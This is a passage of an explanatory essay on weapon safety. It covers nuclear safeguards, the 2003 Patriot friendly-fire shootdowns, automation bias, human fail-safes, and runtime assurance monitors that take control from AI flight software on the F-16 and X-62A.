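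Requiring two signals protects against a single broken sensor or a cut cable, but much less against one event that produces both signals, such as an accidental nuclear explosion near the general staff's headquarters. One argument for the system is that leaders who trust that retaliation is certain have less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. Blair wrote that American commanders, too, had long held authority to order nuclear retaliation under similar conditions, after losing contact with national leaders and seeing signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

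Perimeter and a cautious drone can thus respond to a lost connection in opposite ways. The people who write the requirements, not the technology, determine which response counts as safe, based on which mistake they fear more.

### Sagan's objection

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argues that organisations defeat even good safety designs. His book *The Limits of Safety* (1993) draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents. *Limits of safety*, a short summary of his argument, gives three reasons. Extra safety devices in a complex organisation often create hidden ways for everything to fail together. Its parts are so closely connected that one failure quickly causes others. People also protect their own departments, which limits what anyone learns from near misses.

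One of the book's cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder on the fence, which turned out to be a bear, and set off an alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a fault turned this into a warning that war might have begun. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an official had to drive onto the runway to stop them. An alarm meant to protect against saboteurs had nearly sent nuclear forces into the air.

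*On the Brink*, Sagan's book review in The American Scholar, describes a later example. In August 2007 crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a B-52, which flew them to Louisiana. Nobody checked the missiles properly because everyone assumed that somebody else would. The aircraft stood on runways for more than 24 hours in all without the special guards that nuclear weapons require. The pilots did not know what they were carrying, so in an emergency they would not have followed the right procedures.

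The engineers reply that physical safety features do not depend on anyone's competence at the time. A strong link stays shut whether or not the pilot knows it is there, and a weak link melts without an order. Sagan himself credits Sandia's engineers with important improvements. Weaver reports that most participants at a 2012 workshop on American nuclear weapons were not greatly concerned about the safety of existing warheads and worried more about cost, command and control, and new security threats. The United States has never had an accidental nuclear detonation, although by the arithmetic above that record is weak evidence that the odds are as low as one in a million.

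The reply works for a warhead that already has the features. But an organisation has to decide to install them, and in 1990, about two decades after Sandia proposed the new design, only half of the American stockpile had it. Organisations also choose the codes and keep track of the missiles. Sagan's objection is stronger where safety depends on such decisions than where it depends on a physical property, such as the melting point of a metal.

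### What carries over to autonomous weapons

Walske's criteria apply only until the warhead receives its arming signal. They do not cover whether the target is the right one, because a person has already chosen it by then. Critics of autonomous weapons worry most about a failure after activation, in which the recogniser, the software that classifies sensor data, mistakes a bus for an armoured vehicle. Even a perfect strong link would not prevent this, because the operator did intend to arm the weapon.

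Designers of autonomous weapons cannot apply the principle of incompatibility to the choice of target. After Goldsboro, engineers stopped relying on sensors to tell a deliberate drop from an accidental one and adopted a signal that does not occur in nature. But an autonomous weapon has to respond to whatever is in front of it. Its designers cannot choose what a tank looks like or ensure that no bus resembles one, and an enemy can build a decoy that looks like a tank.

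Authorisation also differs between nuclear weapons and autonomous drones. In the United States only the President can order the use of nuclear weapons, and no President has done so since 1945. Because the decision is so rare, the system can require separate codes, long checks and two people at every step. An army that launches hundreds of cheap drones a day has to leave the decision to junior commanders. It could still require a code to activate each drone, but the code would authorise the launch without confirming any target the drone later selects. If a person had to enter a new code for every target, the drone would no longer be an autonomous weapon.

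Developers also cannot multiply probabilities for learned software as Sandia did for switches. A laboratory can measure the melting points of the materials in a weak link, and these will be the same in an unforeseen fire, but a recogniser's error rate depends on the scenes it processes. Adding a second recogniser helps less than adding a second strong link, because two models trained on similar images are likely to misidentify the same objects.

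Other parts of the nuclear approach do transfer to drones. Designers can keep a drone's explosive isolated until it has flown a set distance from its launcher, use materials that tolerate fire, and lock the weapon so that unauthorized people can't use it. These measures protect the soldiers who store and launch the drone, and anyone nearby if it crashes before arming, but not the passengers on the bus.

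## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the human as fail-safe

In most weapons a person checks whether the target is the right one, and many proposals for making autonomous weapons safe keep a person in place to approve each attack or call it off. Human control did not prevent the US Army's Patriot air defence system from shooting down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003, killing three aircrew. Trained operators were at the controls both times.

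A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers. Its computers classify each object on the radar and show it as an icon on a screen (MIT Technology Review, 2005). In semi-automatic mode the battery fires only if an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon in that mode. Programmers wrote the criteria it used in 2003, so its mistakes are easier to trace than those of software that learns its criteria from data.

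### Three incidents in two weeks

The first aircraft was a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early in the morning of 23 March. It had just begun its descent from about 18,000 feet when a Patriot missile hit it and killed the pilot and navigator.

The next day a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot damaged the radar with a missile that homes in on radar signals, but US Central Command reported no casualties, according to the Associated Press. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, lists this as a third friendly-fire incident, in which the pilot believed the battery was the enemy's.

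On 2 April a Patriot missile shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

### How a Tornado came to look like a missile

An RAF board of inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), traced the first shootdown to a series of ordinary shortcomings. The Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, the kind that attacks radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered models from around the world, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

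Friendly aircraft carry an identification friend or foe (IFF) device that answers a coded radio query. The battery sent its encrypted query and got no reply. The Tornado's device had a fault, most likely a power failure that did not set off a cockpit warning, so the crew did not know it was not answering. Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it.

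The operators had little other information because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach their headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. Their system showed a missile coming straight at them, and the rules of engagement allowed them to fire in self-defence. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. The board found that they had about a minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

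Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, puts the time available to the crew at less than ten seconds. The difference between that and a minute matters because a minute would have let the crew wait for the aircraft to turn.

Three checks were meant to stop the Patriot battery from firing on the Tornado: the software's classification, the IFF query and the operator's judgement. If they had been independent and each had failed once in 100 times (an invented figure), all three would have failed together once in a million. But the software treated a missing IFF reply as evidence that an aircraft was a missile, so the IFF failure helped to cause the misclassification. The operators then relied on the icon, which showed the wrong classification. An aircraft with a failed IFF device and a flight profile like a missile's therefore had barely one effective check to protect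 it.

These problems were known before the shootdowns. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF system "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and its members could not understand why nobody had fixed it. Operational tests of Patriot had also shown that the software misclassified objects. Hawley, an Army psychologist whose laboratory examined the shootdowns at a general's request, found that little of this information had reached the operators or their training. Designers had left people to handle whatever the software could not, without working out what those tasks would be or whether people could do them.

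### The automatic mode and the second shootdown

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, reports that engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s meant to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace where mistakes are much more likely. When the Army introduced it in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the Gulf War of 1991, crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to handle each step. The Army became convinced that the mode worked and changed its guidance after the war.

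After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any launch, so they ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby while leaving the software in automatic mode. The system could still track targets but could not fire until somebody brought a launcher to "ready".

According to Hawley, on 2 April radar interference made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screen. The officer directing the engagement from battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the software was still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. Hawley believes that the interceptor's own radar seeker found no missile and locked on to the F/A-18 instead.

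Central Command's findings, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), give a different account, with no phantom. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile, the headquarters accepted the error, and a second battery then independently made the same mistake. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the headquarters ordered the launch of two missiles.

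It is hard to choose between the two accounts, because Hawley had access to the Army's classified inquiry reports, while Central Command's version is the official conclusion. The weakness differs between them. In Hawley's account, the safe state was sound, but a routine order could take the system out of it, and the officer who gave the order did not realise that it would fire a missile. In Central Command's account, people decided to fire, and adding more people made the mistake harder to correct.

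### What holding fire costs

Holding fire was the obvious safe state for the Tornado and the F/A-18, but it was much less safe for the troops and bases that Patriot was defending. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened those areas. The Defense Science Board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the nine missiles caused any damage or deaths.

Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, asked why Patriots were shooting at aircraft at all when nearly everything in the Iraqi sky was American or British. If the system could not tell a missile from an aircraft, he told the Los Angeles Times, it needed much stricter rules of engagement. That is a good argument about the Tornado, which the battery shot down to protect itself. Stricter rules might not have saved White, because the second battery thought it was firing at a ballistic missile,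 the threat Patriot was there to stop.

After White's death the Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each launch. There is often no time to get that permission when a ballistic missile is incoming, and in Hawley's view the restriction effectively removed Patriot from combat. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so nobody found out how much harm the restriction could have done.

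Whether it is safer for a weapon to fire or hold fire when in doubt depends heavily on the mix of friendly aircraft and enemy missiles in the sky that day, so engineers can't settle the question when they build it. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and the two mistaken shootdowns amount to one in 20,500. American Patriot units made only 11 engagements in the war, however, so 18% of their engagements were against friendly aircraft. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles and the number of mistakes had stayed the same, the share would have been about 1% (2 ÷ 202). The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but were poorly suited to the war that crews were fighting.

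### How much damage before somebody stops it

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) makes the best-known case for keeping a person in control as a safety measure. Scharre, a former Pentagon official, sets aside law and ethics and assumes that the weapon usually works. He focuses on *damage potential*, the damage a failing system can do before a human operator corrects it. This depends on how hazardous the task is and on the time between failure and correction. For a weapon, it also depends on rate of fire, ammunition and range.

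A simple formula captures part of this. If a faulty weapon fires *r* shots a minute at the wrong targets, a supervisor needs *t* minutes to notice and stop it, and it carries *m* shots, then

wrong shots = *r* × *t*, up to a maximum of *m*

Suppose a faulty weapon carries 16 missiles and fires six a minute. If a supervisor takes one minute to stop it, it will fire six by mistake. If nobody is watching, it can fire all 16. If a person has to approve each shot, and learns that the first was a mistake before approving the next, only one goes wrong. The delay matters as much as the rate of fire, so cutting it from one minute to 20 seconds reduces the wrong shots from six to two. With 50 identical weapons that have the same fault, a one-minute delay allows 300 wrong shots.

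Scharre illustrates the point with anti-radar weapons. The American HARM, the type of missile the F-16 fired at the Patriot battery, flies for about four and a half minutes and can search only a small area. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. A Harpy with the same target-recognition fault as a HARM is more likely to find something it should not hit, although it can still destroy only one object. A reusable autonomous drone with several missiles could keep attacking the wrong targets until it had fired them all. If an operator had to approve each attack, they could stop the drone after the first mistake.

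Scharre calls the person a natural fail-safe because the operator may not prevent the first failure but can keep it from being repeated. He argues that in 2003 people contributed to both shootdowns but also regained control and stopped the system, whereas a fully autonomous Patriot might have gone on shooting down friendly aircraft.

The argument is sound for the second and later shots, provided the operator finds out what the first one hit. Patriot has no sensor that can detect that it has hit a friendly aircraft, and Hawley doubts that the crew that fired at the F/A-18 knew what they had hit. Commanders elsewhere reacted to the Tornado's loss, but their remedy did not prevent the next shootdown. It is also unclear how many more aircraft an unsupervised Patriot would have destroyed. Scharre himself thinks the cause of the F/A-18 shootdown was so rare that it probably would not have recurred.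 He considers it entirely possible that the cause of the Tornado shootdown would have recurred, given enough encounters between Patriots and aircraft.

He also claims that people are less prone than software to fail all at once. Identical weapons repeat the same error, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. This is generally right, and it is the best reason to prefer people to a second copy of the program. The argument is weaker when everyone has had the same drills and is looking at the same kind of screen. If Central Command's account is correct, two batteries and a headquarters made the same error within seconds.

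### Normal accidents and circuit breakers

Scharre does not believe better engineering can remove the risk. He draws on Charles Perrow, the sociologist whose theory also influenced Sagan's work on nuclear weapons. Perrow argued that some systems have *normal accidents*, which are rare but inevitable in the long run. Systems are prone to them when they are complex, meaning that parts can interact in ways nobody foresaw, and *tightly coupled*, meaning that one failure leads to the next so quickly that nobody has time to step in.

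Perrow's standard example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal shut down two cooling pumps. Somebody had left a valve closed in the backup system, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. Then a pressure valve stuck open, and its indicator failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

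UNIDIR, the UN disarmament institute, applies the same theory to autonomous weapons in *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016). It expects many of these weapons to be complex and tightly coupled, and concludes that teaming people with machines will not be enough to prevent accidental harm. More automation can make the operator's job harder, because the operator has to work out what the machine is doing before correcting it.

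Perrow's theory treats such accidents as "inevitable" but gives no accident rate, so a government cannot use it to predict whether to expect one disaster in a year or in a century. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme, SUBSAFE, and by 2003 had lost no submarine certified under it. Scharre doubts that armed forces could apply such standards to every autonomous weapon, and Hawley says that Patriot units have never met them. Still, the submarine record suggests that organisations have a good deal of influence over how often "normal" accidents happen.

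The Patriot shootdowns only partly fit the theory. How the faults combined was hard to predict, but several of them were well known. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley had warned about over-reliance on the automatic mode. After the war, a senior member of the Army's investigating team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq.

Loosening the coupling is one remedy, and stock markets have tried it. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost almost 10% of its value within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Regulators responded with measures including *circuit breakers*, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. On one day in August 2015, the breakers tripped more than 1,000 times. Scharre compares the person who approves each attack to a circuit breaker, because the pause for approval separates one engagement from the next.

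As he points out, though, war has no equivalent of a market regulator. This affects whether a safe state exists. When an exchange halts trading in a share, it halts it for everybody, so no trader loses by stopping while others carry on. If an army pauses its own weapons, the enemy can keep firing.

### What a supervisor needs

The ICRC says that to supervise a weapon effectively, a person needs awareness of the situation, enough time, and a means to intervene. The crew of an American F-15E had all three in an example from the Kosovo war that Scharre quotes at length. In April 1999 they were guiding a weapon towards a suspected radar in Serbia, using a camera in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field.

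The Patriot operators could intervene by holding fire or by aborting a missile in flight. They may have had less than ten seconds, but the officer over Serbia managed to intervene with about nine. The Patriot crews' main problem was awareness. The F-15E crew could see the building, while the Patriot crews saw only an icon showing the computer's conclusion. To reject that conclusion, they would have needed information from another source.

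In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, and reported a malfunction. He was right, because satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. His story shows that a person can be a good fail-safe if he has information the machine lacks and is willing to act on it, although it is often told as proof that people in general make good fail-safes.

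### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its performance justifies, so that people stop checking it or accept its advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Hawley found that Patriot's culture encouraged this among crews by emphasising "trusting the system without question". Crews practised fixed drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the most important positions.

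Long periods of watching make the problem worse. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for Hawley's study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". People are bad at staying alert when nothing happens, and they lose track of a situation they no longer control. In Hawley's judgement, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the rules require human control.

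Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how far such trust depends on what people know about AI. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and people's self-confidence also mattered.

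The survey respondents were members of the public, and no aircraft was at risk, so the results are weak evidence of how often a trained crew would make such a mistake. They do give a reason to worry about short training courses, which might replace soldiers' healthy suspicion with misplaced trust without teaching them enough to correct it.

After 2003, Army instructors added training scenarios like those in Iraq and taught operators to question the computer's classification. Scharre writes that the problems behind the shootdowns have since been corrected. Hawley, who watched the later tests, is less confident. In a 2006 trial of new Patriot software, simulated attacks on friendly aircraft and the conditions that lead to them were still all too frequent. A decade later, he reported that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script.

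Other air defences have had the same problem. In December 2024 an American warship in the Red Sea shot down a US Navy Super Hornet after mistaking it for a missile fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen, according to New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI*. Both crew members ejected safely.

### When there is no time for a person

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) argue in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* that the duty to comply with the law of war requires people to act as "fail-safe actors", who prevent a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians or causing them excessive harm. This standard concerns what the person has to achieve, so an operator who has ten seconds to decide and a misleading icon on the screen does not meet it just by being present.

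Scharre accepts that people may add nothing in very fast engagements. He compares these to chess, where a human and a computer together could beat a computer alone in slow games, but with only 30 to 60 seconds per move the human contributed nothing and could even introduce errors. He expected this time limit to rise as computers improved. Defence against a large salvo of missiles resembles the fast game. Hawley, though critical of Patriot, agrees that such attacks require a high level of automation, and warns that operators who trust it too little can also cause a disaster by restricting it.

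When there is slightly more time, software and a human operator can divide the work. The American C-RAM system shoots down rockets and mortar shells aimed at bases. Its software prevents the gun from firing into a zone around each friendly aircraft, a job that computers do more reliably than people. An operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or shell before the gun fires. The two checks use different information, so they are less likely to fail together than the Patriot's were.

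Against a larger or faster attack, even that confirmation takes too long, so the useful human decisions are the ones made beforehand. Commanders can choose when to switch on an automatic mode and what it may shoot at, and can keep their own aircraft out of its way. The Defense Science Board recommended safe corridors for returning aircraft for this reason. The Tornado had followed the published procedure for returning to base, but that procedure did not account for where the Patriot batteries were.

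## Software that takes the controls from an AI pilot

C-RAM's rule against firing into the zone around a friendly aircraft is far simpler than the task of recognising an incoming rocket, so engineers can check it far more thoroughly. *Runtime assurance* uses the same difference by having a simple, checked program monitor a complex one as it runs and take over when the complex one is about to break a limit. The method has saved the lives of fighter pilots and allowed the US Air Force to let learned software fly a fighter jet. In an autonomous weapon, it helps only with dangers that designers can express as a limit on something the weapon can measure.

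### A complex controller and a simple guard

In commercial aviation, engineers have to guard against any dangerous failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. By the rule of thumb used for nuclear accidents, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, and a software update could restart the count. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a way round the problem. Designers leave the complex software largely unproven and concentrate their proofs on a small program between it and the aircraft's controls. In the best-known version, the *Simplex architecture*, the system has four parts:

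- The *primary controller* does the flying. It can be a neural network, some other complex program or a human pilot.
- The *backup controller* does one simple thing, such as levelling the wings and climbing.
- The *monitor* checks whether the aircraft is getting too close to a limit.
- The *decision logic* passes on either the primary controller's command or the backup's.

The guard does not depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers can retrain a neural-network controller without verifying the guard again. Hobbs and colleagues still want some confidence in the primary controller. They also advise against adding a guard where a simple controller could do the whole job, because the guard adds parts that can fail and gives an attacker more to attack.

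The standards body ASTM has published a standard for this layout, F3269. The 2017 version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft*, set out how a developer could show a civil aviation authority that an unmanned aircraft with complex software would fly safely enough. The current version, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), presents runtime assurance as an alternative to "design-time assurance", in which engineers establish that software is safe before it flies.

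An aircraft can have several backups, perhaps one each for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and forbidden airspace, so the decision logic needs an order of priority. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also cross a boundary. It might pull up first and cross the boundary while doing so. That order could determine whether an armed drone enters a neutral country's airspace to avoid a crash.

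### States from which the backup can still recover

Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the states that a rule allows from the smaller set of states that are safe. A *state* is the vehicle's position, speed and other relevant measurements at one moment. If a rule forbids collisions, a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour is in an allowed state, because it has not hit anything yet, but the state is unsafe because braking can no longer prevent the crash. A monitor that waited until then to intervene would be useless.

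Engineers write the rule as an inequality. If *d* is the car's distance from the wall, the rule is *d* ≥ 0. A state is *recoverable* if the backup could take over at that moment and keep to the rule from then on. For a car moving towards the wall at speed *v*, with brakes that slow it at a rate *a*, the recoverable states are those in which

*d* ≥ *v*² / (2*a*)

Many times a second, the monitor predicts where the primary controller's next command would take the vehicle, then simulates the backup taking over from that point. If the simulated recovery breaks no rule and ends in a condition that engineers have already shown to be safe, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise the backup takes over. A car can end its recovery at a standstill, but an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its recovery might end in a level circle.

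The vehicle starts in a recoverable state. Every command the monitor accepts leads to another recoverable state, and if it rejects one, the backup can still recover from the vehicle's current state. The vehicle therefore stays in the recoverable set however bad the primary controller's commands are. The guarantee holds only if the switch happens before the vehicle leaves that set, because outside it, by definition, this backup can no longer prevent the violation.

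In a Simplex system, the primary controller has more freedom when engineers can certify a larger recoverable set for the backup, as Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. With only one cautious backup, the guard will step in early and often. The paper's design for mobile robots switches between several backups to enlarge the set, and it stayed safe when the researchers deliberately introduced faults.

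### When to pull up

For an aircraft descending towards flat ground, the height at which the backup must take over is

height needed = *v*·*t* + *v*² / (2*a*) + margin

Here *v* is the rate of descent, *t* is the delay before the aircraft starts to pull up, and *a* is its net upward acceleration once it does. With a descent of 100 metres a second, a delay of half a second, an acceleration of 40 m/s² and a margin of 50 metres, the backup must take over at 225 metres. Faster descents need much more height:

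| Rate of descent | Height lost in the delay | Height lost in the pull-up | Margin | Takeover height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m/s | 50 m | 125 m | 50 m | 225 m |
| 150 m/s | 75 m | 281 m | 50 m | 406 m |
| 200 m/s | 100 m | 500 m | 50 m | 650 m |

In the first row, the edge of the recoverable set is at 175 metres. At 170 metres the aircraft is still flying normally and has broken no rule, but this backup cannot prevent it from hitting the ground. The margin covers gusts, errors in the altimeter and differences between the real aircraft and the engineers' model of it.

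### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) does this calculation over real terrain. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery, compares it with a digital map of the ground and takes over if that path is about to meet the ground. It then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. Subtracting gravity leaves an upward acceleration of about 39 m/s², close to the figure in the example.

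In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. At that average descent rate of about 270 metres a second, the formula above gives a takeover height of roughly 1,100 metres (3,600 feet).

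The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 13 pilots in 12 incidents. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The laboratory says the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. If both figures are right, and the deaths are spread evenly among the crashes, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 pilot deaths (0.75 × 0.98).

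The 98% figure is a claim about coverage, made by an organisation that helped develop the system. Confirming it would require counting the crashes the system failed to prevent as well as the saves. But the saves are good evidence that the method works, because an unconscious student in a steep dive has little other chance of survival.

Unwanted activations worried the designers at least as much as missed ones. They ranked their requirements as "do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions". One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. In a 1995 study, test pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers used the results to decide that an activation would not be a nuisance if it came less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to pull up. The 50-metre margin in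 the example is half a second at 100 metres a second, so it meets this standard. The standard is a design rule and does not show how often the system has pulled up needlessly in service.

Pilots can also turn Auto GCAS off, or choose a mode with smaller safety margins for flying low. This is a working example of the adjustable risk tolerance that the fortiss white paper recommends for military systems. The pilot who accepts a smaller margin is the person most likely to die if it is too small. With an autonomous weapon, a commander would choose the margin, and people near the target would bear much of the risk.

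### Learned pilots in the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test flight control software. According to The Air Current, the aircraft has a system of "safety trips", dating from the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. The school left this system unchanged when it first installed machine-learning software in 2022. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said this kept the risk of each test no higher than that of an ordinary F-16 flight.

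The first 12 flights took place between 1 and 16 December 2022. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, machine-learning agents fought simulated opponents, some at long range and some in dogfights, and stayed within the boundaries of the real airspace. Engineers could alter an agent after a flight and fly it again within hours, which an official credited in large part to the safety trips. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's advanced research agency, reported no major problems but some differences from the simulations.

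The programme had made 21 test flights by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024), and its engineers had changed more than 100,000 lines of software. That month, the X-62A flew its first dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, says the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a speed that covers that distance in just over a second. The safety pilots never had to disconnect the AI during the dogfights. The Pentagon has classified the results.

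The agents had learned by flying billions of simulated engagements, in which they consistently beat human pilots. But the simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, and the team had to add one before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Engineers also built into the training a rule that pilots had suggested for how fast to close in on an opponent, according to *Autonomy for the World* by Shield AI, one of the companies involved. Such training makes dangerous commands rarer but does not rule them out, as Hobbs and colleagues note, so the aircraft still needed software that could take the controls from the agent.

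The record is encouraging but short. The magazine reports that pilots did not have to take over during the flights before the dogfights either. Even with no interventions in 21 flights, the true rate could be as high as about one flight in seven (3 ÷ 21), and the software kept changing. The number of times a pilot took over is also separate from the number of times software took the controls automatically.

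Test conditions were much easier than those in war, where an enemy would not keep to the limits set for a test. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for testing a similar neural-network controller, assumes clear weather, an altitude range that rules out hitting terrain, and only two aircraft in formation. The team plans and simulates every flight beforehand.

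### Tests since 2024

A hard switch can be rough on a crew, and near a limit the controls may flick back and forth between primary and backup. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a smoother guard on the X-62A in September 2024. It blends the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The weight λ is close to 0 far from the edge of the recoverable set and rises to 1 at the edge. The backup is a 180-degree turn at constant height, which takes the aircraft away from a boundary.

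In 14 test scenarios over five flights, a pilot tried to break limits on height, position and g-force. The aircraft stayed between 18,700 and 22,700 feet, as required, and inside its boundary. It exceeded the g-force limit by fractions of a g because the engineers had used a simplified model of how quickly the aircraft responds. They had also treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored the wind. The overshoots were harmless, but they show that the mathematical guarantee applies to the model, which can differ from the real aircraft. Pushing against the height limits also made the aircraft bob up and down. Singletary runs a company that develops such software commercially, which is a reason for independent tests.

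The pilot in those flights was human. The method should work equally well with an AI, since the guard's response does not depend on where a command comes from. An earlier paper, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), tested a related guard in simulation on a model of the X-62A flown by a neural network. The guard overrode the network to avoid another aircraft.

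In 2025, students at the Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin trained AI agents to dodge missiles. They flew at least five of the agents on the X-62A against simulated missiles, according to Aerospace America. The crew took over when the engagement ended or the agent exceeded a safety limit. In one test, to turn left, the agent banked right and pushed the nose down, lifting the crew out of their seats. A guard that limits g-force and height intervenes only when the aircraft comes too near a limit, however strangely it is flying.

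In April 2026, AI agents used a live infrared sensor to steer the X-62A towards a real target aircraft. They made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). A parallel project tested "enhanced safety rules" meant to keep autonomous vehicles within limits their users set. Kohler reports these tests in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* but gives no results for the rules.

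The Air Force also wants uncrewed jets to fly alongside its fighters. One of them, Anduril's YFQ-44A, has flown with an inert air-to-air missile (The Aviationist, 2026). But the published evidence on safety monitors still comes mainly from the X-62A, where a person in the cockpit takes the controls when a monitor trips. On an uncrewed aircraft, the backup has to complete the recovery and decide what to do next, or hand over to an operator by radio.

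### Limits that a monitor can enforce

Runtime assurance can enforce a range of limits on a weapon, each with its own backup:

| Limit | What the monitor checks | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Height above the floor is at least what a pull-up needs | Pull up |
| Speed | Speed is below the maximum, with a margin | Reduce thrust |
| Position | Distance to the boundary is at least what a turn needs | Turn away |
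| No-fire zone | The predicted point of impact is outside the zone, with a margin | Withhold the shot |
| Number of shots | Shots fired are fewer than the number allowed | Withhold the shot |

(US guidance for unmanned weapons has a related idea, "deterministic checkpoints".)

The position limit works much like the ground example. An aircraft heading straight for a boundary needs room equal to the radius of its turn, which is *v*² / (*g* × tan φ), where *g* is gravity and φ is the angle of bank. A drone flying at 50 metres a second and banking at 45 degrees needs about 255 metres. Adding half a second's delay and a 50-metre margin brings the total to 330 metres. At 100 metres a second, the total is just over 1,100 metres.

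A shell cannot be called back after firing, so the monitor has to check the predicted impact before the weapon fires. An unguided munition leaves the recoverable set once it is fired, but a guided one may stay in it for longer. The weapon that the F-15E crew steered away from a church in 1999 was still recoverable three seconds before impact.

A limit on the number of shots is crude but very dependable. It sets the maximum *m* in the earlier formula for wrong shots, and the monitor needs only a counter to enforce it.

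### Why target identity does not fit

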